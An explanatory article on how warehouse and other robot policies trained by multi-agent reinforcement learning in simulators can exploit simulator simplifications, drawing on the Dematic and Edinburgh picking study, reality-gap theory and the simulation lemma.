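# Simulator simplifications and the behaviour of learned multi-robot and human-robot policies

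## How robot teams are trained in simulation

Mobile robots carry goods through many warehouses and factories, often alongside people, and must repeatedly decide where to go next. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for those decisions by hand. A computer program can instead learn the rules by trying out decisions, receiving a numerical reward when they turn out well, and adjusting. A learned rule that maps what a worker observes to what it does is called a *policy*. Training several policies together in a shared environment is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

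Most of this trial and error takes place in a simulator, a program that models the building and everyone in it. To keep the model simple, simulators may let workers pass through one another, and they usually leave out fatigue, illness and breakdowns. A policy can come to depend on these simplifications during training and then behave differently when it directs real machines and people.

### Order picking

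Much of the warehouse research concerns order picking, which means fetching the items in a customer's order and bringing them to a delivery point. An order consists of order-lines, each naming one item and a quantity. Managers measure order picking by the *pick rate*, the number of order-lines completed per hour.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) describes two forms of warehouse picking, person-to-goods and goods-to-person. (Most of the researchers work at Dematic, a maker of warehouse systems, or at the University of Edinburgh.) In person-to-goods picking, people travel the aisles. They used to push a cart, but in the robot-assisted version an automated guided vehicle (AGV) carries the order from shelf to shelf, and a *picker* meets it at each one and loads the item. In goods-to-person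 picking, the storage containers move to a fixed station, where a human operator takes out what the order requires. Goods-to-person systems handle more orders, but they are expensive to build and harder to adjust, so mainly large operations buy them. A person-to-goods warehouse can add AGVs with little change to the building.

The robot-assisted version splits one job between two workers who have to be at the same shelf at the same time, so whichever arrives first has to wait.

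### One picker and one AGV

Mathematically, such a situation is a *partially observable stochastic game*. The smallest warehouse example has one picker, one AGV and an order with two lines.

The *state* $s_t$ is everything about the warehouse at step $t$ that affects what happens next, including where the two workers are, where they are heading, and what the AGV already holds. Each worker receives only part of this, its *observation*. In Krnjaic and colleagues' set-up, all workers observe each other's current and target locations. Pickers also observe every AGV's order, but an AGV observes only its own. This restriction has no effect when there is a single AGV, but their largest layouts have sixteen, and no AGV can observe what the other fifteen still have to collect after their current stop.

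Each worker's policy $\pi^i$ uses the history of its observations to select an action, which here is a location to go to. A standard shortest-path routine steers the worker there, and the worker counts as busy until it arrives. The two workers' choices form a joint action $a_t$, and a *transition function* $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The function must take both choices together because an item moves onto the AGV only if the picker and the AGV are both at the shelf.

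During training, the simulator is the transition function. Its code determines how many steps a walk takes, whether two AGVs can pass in an aisle, and whether the picker turns up. The policy has no other source of information about these things.

Rewards define success for the policies. Krnjaic and colleagues give the picker 0.1 for putting an item on an AGV. The AGV gets 0.1 for receiving the item and another 0.1 for delivering the finished order. Both lose 0.01 at every time step. If the AGV reaches the first shelf at step 6 and the picker arrives at step 9, each earns 0.1 for the pick after accumulating 0.09 in penalties. An extra delay of ten steps cancels the reward for one pick, so durations strongly affect what the policies learn to prefer.

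One complete run of the task is an *episode*. In this case it ends when the workers have completed 80 orders. Other designs add a time limit: in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026), an episode stops when every robot has reached its goal or when the allotted steps run out. Over an episode of $T$ steps, worker $i$ collects the return

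$$G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r^i_t$$

where $r^i_t$ is its reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With the value of 0.99 that the Dematic and Edinburgh team chose, a reward 100 steps away is worth a little over a third of the same reward now. Each policy aims for the highest expected return given how the other workers behave. Since the other workers are learning too, the picker faces an environment that keeps changing as the AGV improves, which is a large part of what makes MARL harder than training a single robot.

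### Why the training does not happen in the warehouse

Krnjaic and colleagues trained for 10,000 episodes. Each episode in their smallest person-to-goods layout has about 400 order-lines, and the trained workers completed roughly 1,000 an hour in simulated time, so an episode lasts about 24 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 episodes would take some 4,000 hours in a real warehouse, or five and a half months of work around the clock, and very few parcels would ship on time during the training. The estimate is low, because the policies choose more or less at random in the early episodes and would take longer to finish them. It also covers only one algorithm in one layout. The paper compares six learning algorithms in four such layouts, which would take more than eight years by the same calculation.

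Training robots in the real world can also be dangerous. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its robot simulator, lists high-speed collisions, hardware malfunctions and movement among unpredictable people as events that are hard to reproduce and put equipment and people at risk. Data from real sites also over-represents normal conditions, so a robot trained only on that data would be poorly prepared for unusual ones. A simulator can reproduce a collision as often as needed, but only if someone has programmed collisions into it.

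Companies that already run large robot fleets can train models on operating records instead of simulations. Amazon Robotics trained the models in *DeepFleet* (2025) on the recorded positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of its warehouse robots. Such records contain no simulator assumptions, but they show only what happened under the control software then in use, not what would have followed from decisions that software never made. A firm designing a new site has no records at all. Simulation is still the usual tool for studying untried decisions and new sites. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, state that using simulation output as training data assumes the simulation represents the real system faithfully and in enough detail.

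### Simulators from coarse to fine

The coarsest kind is event-based. It keeps a clock and a list of future events. In *Validating Warehouse Picking Strategies Using Simulation*, Khumprom, Kongkaew and colleagues (2025) describe one they wrote for a plumbing-equipment firm in Thailand. They used it to compare storage rules, not to train policies, but the mechanism is the same. When a picker starts an order, the program checks the stock, adds a walking time and a handling time to the current time, and schedules the start of the next order for that time. The clock then jumps to the next event on the list. In their experiments the walking and handling times were constants. Such a program doesn't need to track the picker's position along an aisle, so it can represent a hold-up there only as a longer walking time, which someone has to set.

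In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), Sengupta, Liu and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania trained a policy in an event-based simulator. The policy decides which storage containers go to human stations and which to robotic ones for repacking. The simulator tracks queues, station capacities and the contents of containers, but leaves out low-level physics. A robotic station's chance of emptying a container is one divided by the number of items in it. The *decision step*, the simulated time between two moments at which a policy may act, is one minute, so the policy acts 1,440 times per simulated day. An episode covers ten days. *SOAR* (2026), which concerns robots that carry whole shelves to people, has no fixed step. Its policy acts when a robot becomes idle, has picked up a shelf,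 or has finished a delivery.

A grid simulator divides the floor into cells and time into equal steps. RWARE, a widely used example from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020), has robots that move forward, rotate, and load or unload a shelf. Each robot observes the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and earns a reward only for a completed delivery. Grids are also the usual setting for multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the problem of planning collision-free routes for many robots. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) trains policies on grid maps with 80 to 120 robots over 800 steps. A grid simulator records which cell each robot occupies, so it can represent a blocked aisle. It does not model acceleration or braking distance, and every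 action takes a whole number of steps.

Abstract continuous simulators give up the cells and compute positions and speeds as ordinary numbers. Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2022), in *VMAS*, use flat shapes that forces push around. At each time step $\delta t$ the program updates the velocity $\dot{x}$ and then the position $x$ of every body:

$$\dot{x}(t+1) = (1-\zeta)\,\dot{x}(t) + \frac{f(t)}{m}\,\delta t, \qquad x(t+1) = x(t) + \dot{x}(t+1)\,\delta t$$

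Here $m$ is the body's mass, $\zeta$ is a damping coefficient, and $f$ is the sum of the force the policy applies, gravity if the scenario has any, and a force that pushes two bodies apart when they come too close. The simulator does not model steering, so every robot can immediately move in any direction, which a forklift cannot do.

Physics engines are among the most detailed simulators. *Isaac Lab* simulates three-dimensional bodies with joints and contacts, as well as motors, cameras and laser scanners, and it renders photorealistic images for policies that work from camera input.

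Simulating all this detail takes computing time, and training requires a great deal of simulated experience. Even for teams of two to four robots in RWARE, Papoudakis and colleagues ran 40 million steps with algorithms that discard experience after each update, and 4 million with algorithms that store and reuse it. Researchers often retrain from scratch for each team size, as in both the communication-loss study and the path-finding study. Bettini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that realistic multi-robot simulators were too slow for MARL. They cited a finding that such simulators could stall completely with as few as 12 robots, whereas their own ran 30,000 copies of a simulation in parallel in under ten seconds. They also argued that simplifying the physics loses little, because deciding where each robot should go can usually be separated from controlling its wheels.

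Speed is less of a problem for physics engines now that they can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once on graphics processors. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), for example, trains a robot fleet in NVIDIA's engine. Smaller time steps and more exact numerical methods still make motion more accurate but slow the simulation, so fewer episodes fit in a given amount of training time. Some designers compromise between accuracy and speed. The simulator in *Train a Real-world Local Path Planner in One Hour* (2023) uses a flat map and simplified motion so that many varied copies can run together.

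*Fidelity* means how closely a simulator reproduces a given aspect of the real system. A simulator can be excellent on one aspect and crude on another, so the order from coarse to fine is not a ranking of general quality. In the factory study, the robots' simulated laser scanners match those on the physical robots, but when a robot reaches a machine with a finished part, the program assumes that the robot has collected it, without simulating the arm's movement or the chance of dropping the part. The Amazon simulator has almost no physics, but it models queues and the capacities of human and robotic stations fairly carefully.

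### The reality gap

The differences between a simulator and the world that change how a policy performs are the *reality gap*. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define it formally. Its main part, the dynamics gap, is

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[ D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

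The first term is the average difference, under some measure $D$, between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what does happen, taken over the situations $s$ and actions $a$ that occur in the real environment $\mathcal{M}_r$. A second term does the same for sensor readings. The survey distinguishes this measure from the *performance gap*, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, which is the difference between the returns the same policy gets in simulation and in the real environment.

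A policy trained in a simulator with many errors may still perform well on real robots if its behaviour does not depend on those errors. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, aims to produce such policies. Even one small error may make a policy perform badly on real robots if the policy learned to exploit it during training. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors.

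The survey sorts the causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Most are physical, such as joints that flex, batteries whose voltage drops under load, friction, noisy depth cameras and motors that respond late. A few are not physical. Simulated people tend to be simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions. Episodes may begin from arrangements nobody could set up in a real building, and rewards may use information no real sensor supplies.

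For warehouse teams, it helps to separate gaps in physics and sensing from gaps in the *task model*, a distinction the survey does not make. The task model covers who is present, what they can do and how long things take. The goods-to-person simulator of Krnjaic and colleagues does not model the human operator at the delivery station. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise existing warehouse simulators for often omitting both the differences in how robots move and the random failures that interrupt their work. Omitting the differences in movement is a physics gap, while omitting the failures is mostly a task-model gap at the level of a whole team, because failures mainly affect which robots are available.

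Task-model gaps fit the formula above less well than physical ones do, because the formula compares two predictions about the same situation. A simulator that cannot represent a picker on a break makes no prediction about that situation, so there is nothing to compare.

A simulator's simplifications can also greatly affect what a policy does. Sengupta and colleagues trained one version of their policy with limits on the workload of human and robotic stations, among other constraints, and another with throughput as its only goal. The unconstrained policy emptied about 62 containers an hour, compared with 21 for the constrained one, but it did so by loading the human stations far beyond their capacity. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, but a simulator whose designer had forgotten to include limits on human workload would reward the same behaviour, and the training results would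 show no sign of the mistake.

Errors in the simulated physics affect policies that choose destinations less directly. The policies in the Dematic and Edinburgh work leave the driving to other software, so wheel friction or motor lag affects them, if at all, by making a trip take somewhat longer. An absent picker or a blocked aisle changes which destination is the right one, and a more detailed model of the wheels would not add either to the simulator.

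## A warehouse simulator that published its assumptions

Most of the Dematic and Edinburgh simulator's omissions are in its task model. Krnjaic and colleagues listed the omissions in the first two versions of their paper, posted in December 2022 and July 2023, but not in the third, posted in August 2024. The learned policy in the first version lost to one of the industry's standard rules, but the learned policies in the second beat that rule under the same listed assumptions.

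### The rules the policies had to beat

The project compares its policies with two heuristics, hand-written rules that warehouses already use. Under "Pick, Don't Move", each picker works in one zone and serves the AGVs that stop there. The walks are short, but a picker in a quiet zone has nothing to do while AGVs wait in a busy one. Under "Follow Me", pickers accompany AGVs around the building, so they don't get stuck in quiet zones, but they walk more.

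The better rule depends on the building, the number of AGVs per picker and where the popular items are. Krnjaic and colleagues argue that learning is preferable because adapting heuristics to each warehouse takes a lot of engineering. A learned policy could also mix the two rules, keeping a picker near the same shelves most of the time and sending it further when AGVs accumulate elsewhere.

### A manager, the workers and a path routine

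In the project's hierarchical designs, a manager policy first assigns each worker to a zone. The worker's policy then selects a location inside that zone, and the shortest-path routine steers the worker there. The manager and worker policies learn together, but the routine does not learn.

Adding a manager reduces the number of options each worker has to choose from. In the project's large layout, a worker without a manager chooses among 1,276 item locations. If each of the 22 aisles were a zone, the manager would choose among 22 zones and the worker among 58 locations. This makes little difference early in training, when choices are close to random. It helps later, because once the manager has learned that an aisle is worth visiting, the worker only has to tell 58 locations apart.

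All the learning algorithms in the comparison are *actor-critic* methods. The actor is the policy itself. The critic is a second function, $V$, that estimates the return a worker can expect from its current observation $o$. After a decision earns reward $r$ and leads to a new observation $o'$, the program computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(o') - V(o)$$

Training makes the policy more likely to repeat a decision in similar circumstances if $\delta$ is positive, meaning the decision turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if $\delta$ is negative. A picker that reaches a shelf and finds no AGV there will usually produce a negative $\delta$, because the time penalty has accumulated with no pick reward to offset it.

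The algorithms differ in how much the workers learn from each other. In Independent Actor-Critic, every worker has its own networks and learns only from its own experience. In Shared Network Actor-Critic (SNAC), workers use a common network, so one picker's experience immediately changes how the other pickers behave. Shared Experience Actor-Critic keeps the networks separate but also trains each one on other workers' experience, giving more weight to decisions that the learner would have been likely to make. The comparison includes these three algorithms and a hierarchical version of each, which adds a manager, for a total of six. HSNAC, the hierarchical version of SNAC, is the one that version 1 compares with the heuristics.

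### Four buildings

The extended report that Krnjaic and colleagues published with version 2 describes the four layouts.

| Layout | Item locations | Aisles | Pickers | AGVs | Average order-lines per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-pick area | 200 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Medium | 400 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Large | 1,276 | 22 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Two areas joined by a corridor | 1,392 | 12 + 12 | 4 | 16 | 2 |

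A fast-pick area stores the most frequently ordered items separately from the main storage. The large layout is taken directly from a Dematic customer's site. The two-area layout represents a warehouse that has to keep some goods separate, such as chilled food or clothes on hangers. It has four AGVs per picker, while the others have two, so its AGVs are more likely to wait for a picker. A single corridor connects its two halves.

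The floor plans are therefore fairly realistic, and at least one is of a real building. The simplifications are in how the workers move and work.

### The printed assumptions

Versions 1 and 2 give the following conditions for the simulated warehouse:

- The building is at one-third scale, and every worker moves at 1.66 metres per second, whether it is an AGV or a picker.
- A worker that has chosen a destination keeps going until it arrives. It cannot change its mind on the way.
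- Workers do not collide.
- Loading an item takes no time once the picker and the AGV are both at the location.
- The number of workers stays fixed. Nobody breaks down, and nobody's productivity falls.
- The warehouse handles orders first in, first out.

A real warehouse could adopt some of these simplifications as operating rules. It could work first in, first out, and it could enforce the commitment to a destination, at least for the AGVs, whose software can reject new instructions until a trip ends. But no warehouse could make loading take no time or ensure that no worker ever breaks down.

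Version 1 ignores collisions partly because it leaves collision avoidance to the vehicle management system, the software that directs traffic in an automated warehouse. Such a system often prevents a collision by making one vehicle wait, but the simulator leaves out the waiting too. In the layout with a single corridor, all 20 workers could therefore go through it at once without delay.

Version 1 also states that each decision step lasts five seconds. At 1.66 metres per second, a worker covers 8.3 metres of the scaled-down building in that time. Krnjaic and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse step sacrifices some performance. They accepted this to reduce training time and report a 13,021-fold speed-up.

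Several of these assumptions raise the pick rate, so the simulated rates are not forecasts for a real site. At the smallest layout's rate of roughly 1,000 order-lines an hour, each of the four pickers finishes a line about every 14 seconds, which includes walking but no time for taking the item off the shelf. If handling took ten seconds per line (an illustrative figure) and the pickers were the bottleneck, the rate would fall to about 590 lines an hour. The one-third scale also raises the rate by shortening the walks.

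The comparison between controllers is more defensible than the pick rates themselves, because the heuristics ran in the same simulator, with the same short walks and instant loading. But the learned policies had thousands of episodes to adjust to a warehouse where aisles never block and colleagues always turn up, whereas the heuristics are fixed rules from outside the simulator. Some of the learned policies' advantage may come from that adjustment, but how much cannot be determined from the pick rates alone.

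### Results in the first two versions

In version 1, HSNAC's pick rate was 23.2% higher than that of Pick, Don't Move but lower than that of Follow Me, a hand-written rule. Even a warehouse manager who fully trusted the simulator would have chosen Follow Me.

In version 2, the hierarchical algorithms beat both heuristics and the learning algorithms without a manager. The printed assumptions had not changed, so no announced change in them explains the better result. The result also does not show that the policies would work if those assumptions did not hold.

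The later experiments account for training luck more carefully than many in this field. Krnjaic and colleagues trained every algorithm five times, starting from different random numbers (seeds) each time. They plotted the interquartile mean, an average that discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results, with a 95% confidence interval. The interval indicates how much the outcome might change if someone repeated the training, but it doesn't indicate how the outcome would change in a building where loading takes time, because all five runs used the same simulator.

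### Pickers racing to the same AGV

The pick rate doesn't show how the policies achieve it, so the project's researchers also watched videos from the game engine that displays the simulated warehouse, and recorded how far each worker travelled and how long it stood still.

In version 1 the learned pickers raced each other to AGVs. They also walked much further: 2,299 metres, compared with 1,104 metres under the heuristic in the comparison. The text of the paper puts the increase at 70.23%, which understates it by the usual reckoning. The calculation behind that percentage divides the difference by the mean of the two distances:

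$$\frac{2299-1104}{(2299+1104)/2} = 70.23\%$$

Dividing by the heuristic's distance instead gives 108%, so the learned pickers walked slightly more than twice as far. Three other percentages in version 1 also use the mean as the denominator. The 23.2% gain in pick rate does not, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70.23%.

Krnjaic and colleagues point out that no reward in their system relates to distance travelled. The only penalty for walking is the time penalty, which a picker also receives when it stands still. In version 1 this penalty was 0.05 per step.

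Consider an idle picker that could set off for an AGV $n$ steps away, with another picker heading for the same one. Let $p$ be the chance of getting there first and $c$ the penalty per step. With the reward of 0.1 for a pick, and ignoring the discount factor, the expected results are

$$\text{go: } 0.1p - cn \qquad\qquad \text{stay: } -cn$$

The penalty is the same whether the picker goes or stays, so going is better by $0.1p$, which is positive however small the chance. The trip can be a mistake only if a better pick comes up in the meantime, because the picker cannot change its destination once it has committed to one. When no such pick is likely, sending the picker is the better choice.

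One picker loads the item and collects the reward, and the other has to carry on to a shelf where there is nothing left to do, so its walk is wasted for the team. Individual rewards encourage this, since each picker gains from being the one that makes the pick. A team reward would remove that incentive but make it harder for a picker to learn which of its own decisions had helped.

Several of the published assumptions make the race less of a drawback than it would be in a real warehouse. Two pickers heading for the same shelf cannot get in each other's way, and pickers move as fast at the end of the day as at the start. The simulator also treats human and robot pickers identically. Doubling the distance means more battery charging for a robot, but it may make a person's shift much more tiring, and a person may well refuse to run to a shelf that a colleague is about to reach.

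According to the extended report, distance travelled fell as training went on, even though nothing directly rewarded shorter distances. The time penalty probably explains this, because a shorter route to a useful pick also earns the reward sooner. The extra walking is therefore not simply a sign that training failed. Training removes some pointless travel, but nothing discourages a journey that adds no penalty for the picker and might lead to a reward.

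Low idle time could easily hide the problem, because it may mean that workers are doing useful work or that they are travelling needlessly. Krnjaic and colleagues warn that the measure is hard to interpret for this reason. A manager who looked only at pick rate and idle time might mistake a race between two pickers for good use of staff.

### Zones that nobody programmed

The extended report also compares the learned pickers in the large layout to see whether they divide the building between them. It uses *cosine similarity*, a measure of how closely two patterns match. Under Follow Me, all pairs of pickers were about equally similar, as expected if every picker goes everywhere. Under Pick, Don't Move, the zones were clearly visible.

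The hierarchical policies fell between the two heuristics. A picker tended to overlap heavily with one or two others, which suggests that small groups were sharing an area. Without a manager, SNAC produced no such grouping and the other two algorithms produced only a little. Krnjaic and colleagues interpret the pattern as a degree of zoning that emerged during training. The manager makes this more likely because it can direct workers only by choosing a zone for them, but it was not instructed to keep sending the same picker to the same part of the building.

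Unlike strict zones, a shared area lets one picker take over when another is busy. But it also puts several pickers within reach of the same AGV, which can start a race. The evidence for the grouping is modest because the report shows four training runs per algorithm, all in one layout.

### The third version and the missing field trial

The August 2024 version also covers goods-to-person picking, and the project now has a companion simulator called TA-RWARE. This version omits the list of assumptions, but that is not evidence that the simulator had become more realistic. Authors cut such lists for many reasons, including page limits, and a reader who has only the latest version cannot tell which of the old assumptions still hold.

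The project did aim to move beyond simulation, and version 1 of the paper describes a planned proof of concept. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Industrial Fellowships 2022* lists the work under a fellowship held by Stefano Albrecht, one of the paper's authors. According to the University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Dr. Stefano V. Albrecht awarded RAEng Industrial Fellowship*, the project will develop and demonstrate its methods in real warehouse systems with Dematic and its parent company, KION.

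Neither Dematic nor the university appears to have published results from such a demonstration. All the pick rates and walking distances above come from the simulator, as does the ranking against the two heuristics.

Inside Logistics' *Dematic, GreyOrange partner to expand AI-driven warehouse automation* (2026) reports that Dematic will offer related software from another company, GreyOrange's GreyMatter platform, which coordinates robots and workflows. Dematic says this will help customers coordinate mobile robots and human work within one system. The partnership doesn't mean the Edinburgh method failed, since a supplier can sell a partner's product while continuing its own research.

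## How a wrong assumption changes what a policy learns

If a simulator's assumption gives a decision more reward than it would get in a real building, training makes the policy more likely to make that decision, and the policy keeps making it outside the simulator.

### Two aisles

Suppose a picker can get the same item from either of two aisles. The near aisle is busy and takes 20 seconds to reach, while the far one is always free and takes 30. With probability $p$ somebody blocks the near aisle, which adds 40 seconds. The expected times are

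$$\text{near: } 20 + 40p \qquad\qquad \text{far: } 30$$

The times are equal at $p = 0.25$. Below that, the picker should go to the near aisle, and above it, to the far one. A simulator in which workers pass through each other has no blocking, so the near aisle always takes 20 seconds. The policy therefore learns to choose the near aisle every time, whatever $p$ is in the real building.

With $p = 0.2$, the near aisle actually takes 28 seconds on average. The simulator's estimate is 8 seconds too low, but the near aisle is still the right choice, so a perfect simulator would have produced the same policy. Trips take longer because the real task is harder, not because the policy chose the wrong aisle. With $p = 0.5$, the near aisle takes 40 seconds on average, and choosing it adds an average of 10 seconds per trip. Just past the threshold, at $p = 0.26$, the simulator's estimate is 10.4 seconds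 too low, but the wrong choice adds an average of only 0.4 seconds per trip.

A simplification is harmless if it doesn't change how the choices rank. For example, if taking an item off the shelf needs ten seconds in both aisles, a simulator that leaves this out makes every duration ten seconds too short but doesn't change which aisle the policy learns to choose.

The same distinction appears in the theory of simulators learned from data. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator without the static reproduces the scene badly but gives every policy the correct value, because the static does not affect reward. They also point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy may then learn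 to visit repeatedly.

A more realistic simulator can produce a worse policy. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) describes training small humanoid robots to play football together. Some changes meant to add realism stopped the robots from learning teamwork at all, apparently because the harder physics left them with too little experience of playing as a team. The researchers instead made the simulator less realistic, with robots about four times their real size and a goal half as wide.

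### Costs that the simulator leaves out

The two-aisle policy goes wrong because it overuses actions that the simulator should penalise but doesn't. The racing pickers in the Dematic and Edinburgh work are a milder case, since the simulator penalised walking no more than standing still. Robots trained to navigate buildings have also learned to slide along walls where the simulator allowed it.

*Into My Arms* (2026) trained a care robot to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. Its simulator fixed the wheelchair in place, and some policies learned to push hard against it to help position the person, which would have tipped a real chair. After the paper enlarged the chair's collision shape in the simulator, the robot no longer touched the real chair.

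In *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a robot had to place a can beside a pot but sometimes struck the pot instead. In simulation, the contact could send the pot unrealistically far, enough for the program that checks the final positions to count the attempt as a success. On the physical robot, the same blow moved the pot much less, and the attempt often failed.

A robotic fish built at ETH Zurich shows the mechanism most clearly. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, used a cheap model of water that computes thrust only from how fast the tail is moving at that instant. For a stroke of amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$,

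$$v = 2\pi f A, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

In the model, halving the amplitude of the tail's stroke and doubling its frequency leaves the thrust unchanged. The model omits the wake that earlier strokes leave in real water, where the two movements may not be equivalent. A policy with direct control of the tail motor settled on a small, rapid flutter.

The researchers had fitted their water model to tail movements between 1 and 4 Hz, but only 44% of the flutter's power (measured on the tail's velocity) lay below 4 Hz. They then had the policy act through a signal generator with a frequency ceiling, which raised the share to 97% in simulation. That policy worked on the real fish in an outdoor pool, coming within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 undisturbed targets. It did so even though its training had also used a motor model that turned out to be very unlike the real motor.

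A crude simulator may be good enough if the policy cannot leave the region where the simulator is roughly right. However, Maloney and colleagues never ran the fluttering policy on the fish, so its failure there is expected but untested.

### Situations that never come up

A neural network produces a decision for any observation, even one unlike anything in its training. If a situation never occurs in the simulator, no reward has ever corrected the decision for it.

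In a simulator where pickers never take breaks, an AGV's wait at a shelf normally ends with a picker arriving and a reward, so the critic learns to predict a good return from waiting. If the only nearby picker has left the building, the AGV may keep waiting, or it may do something sensible by luck. A designer can often predict how leaving out a cost will change the policy, but the effect of leaving out a situation is harder to predict because it depends on what the network happened to learn in other situations.

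*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) provides a possible example of a wrong assumption changing what a policy learns. Singh trained neural networks to predict a four-legged robot's next state, using a published recording of 200 seconds of walking in which the robot never falls. Singh then trained policies with these networks as the simulators and ran the policies in a conventional physics simulator, where the robot fell or stood still under every policy.

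The missing falls are probably only part of the reason. The training recordings amounted to 0.13% of the data the original system's developers reported using, and the one model those developers released produced policies that walked. Singh worked alone and used no physical robot. Still, the study gives a reason not to rely on average accuracy. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the released model with new data, and all of them predicted the next state better than the original, but 13 produced failing policies.

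### Durations in the wrong proportion

Many decisions in a warehouse trade one kind of time against another. Suppose a picker can either wait 15 seconds for an AGV or walk 30 seconds to one already at a shelf. Waiting is faster. If the simulator shrinks distances to a third but keeps the wait at 15 seconds, the walk takes 10 seconds and the policy learns to walk.

The simulator misleads the policy by changing the ratio of waiting time to walking time. Shortening both, to 5 seconds of waiting and 10 of walking, would have kept waiting shorter than walking, although the discount factor could still shift a close decision because rewards would arrive in fewer steps.

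A wrong ratio can also lead a policy to walk either too much or too little. In the first two versions of the Dematic and Edinburgh paper, walks were a third of their real length and loading took no time. Walking therefore took too long relative to loading, but it would take too little time relative to any delay that kept its full length. We can't predict whether the pickers will walk too much just from knowing that trips are too short.

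### What the simulation lemma can guarantee

A mathematical result limits how far apart a policy's simulated and real returns can be. Kearns and Singh (no connection with the legged-robot study) proved this *simulation lemma* in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

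Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment when it starts in state $s$, and $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same quantity in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The other two symbols measure the simulator's errors. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward for any state. $\epsilon_T$ is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities for any state, where the total is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states. If somebody blocks an aisle with probability $p$ and the simulator has no blocking, its probability is $p$ too high for a free aisle and $p$ too low for a blocked one, so $\epsilon_T = 2p$.

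A wrong transition can affect every later reward, and the simulator can make such an error at every step, so the second term contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice. Reward errors do not change later states, so they contribute this factor only once. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats them as less serious.

At the discount factor of 0.99 that Krnjaic and colleagues chose, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. If the rewards are exact, the bound becomes $4{,}950\,\epsilon_T$, which exceeds the highest possible return of 100 once $\epsilon_T$ is slightly above 0.02. Beyond that point, the bound adds nothing to the fact that both returns lie between the minimum and the maximum. Omitting an event with a chance of about 1% per step is enough to make $\epsilon_T$ this large.

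The two returns are guaranteed to differ by no more than 5% of the maximum only if the events the simulator omits happen no more than about once in 2,000 steps. With five-second steps, that is about one event in the whole building every two hours and 45 minutes. A simulator that leaves out blocked aisles, breaks and breakdowns is very unlikely to meet this standard.

Lobel and Parr derived a tighter bound, which gives about 50 instead of 99 for an omitted event with a 1% chance. They constructed two environments that differ by exactly that much, one of which has an extra event leading to a state that never yields another reward, so no better bound is possible without further information. Blocked aisles usually clear, so the loss in a warehouse should be far smaller, but neither bound reflects this.

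The lack of a guarantee is therefore weak evidence against a policy. In the two-aisle example with $p = 0.2$, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.4 for a trip to the near aisle. This is far too large for the lemma to give a guarantee at this discount factor, but the policy still makes the best choice.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose now that both aisles really take 30 seconds, and that the simulator's figure for each is equally likely to be 27 or 33 seconds. Each figure is correct on average, but a learner chooses the aisle with the lower one, so the chosen aisle's figure is too low on average. In three cases out of four at least one figure is 27, so the chosen aisle's figure averages 28.5. With ten such aisles it averages almost exactly 27.

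Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect *simulation optimisation bias*. They consider a simulator whose physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction, are random draws from a distribution. $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the return under $\xi$ of a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is its average return over the $n$ draws that training happens to use. Then

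$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

The left side is the winning policy's average score in its own training simulators. The right side is the best score any policy can achieve over the whole distribution.

The inequality holds because, on every set of draws, the winner scores at least as high as the policy with the best true performance. The winner's average score is therefore at least as high as the best policy's average score, which equals that policy's true performance because the draws are representative. Since the winner's true performance cannot exceed the best policy's, its training score overstates its true performance on average.

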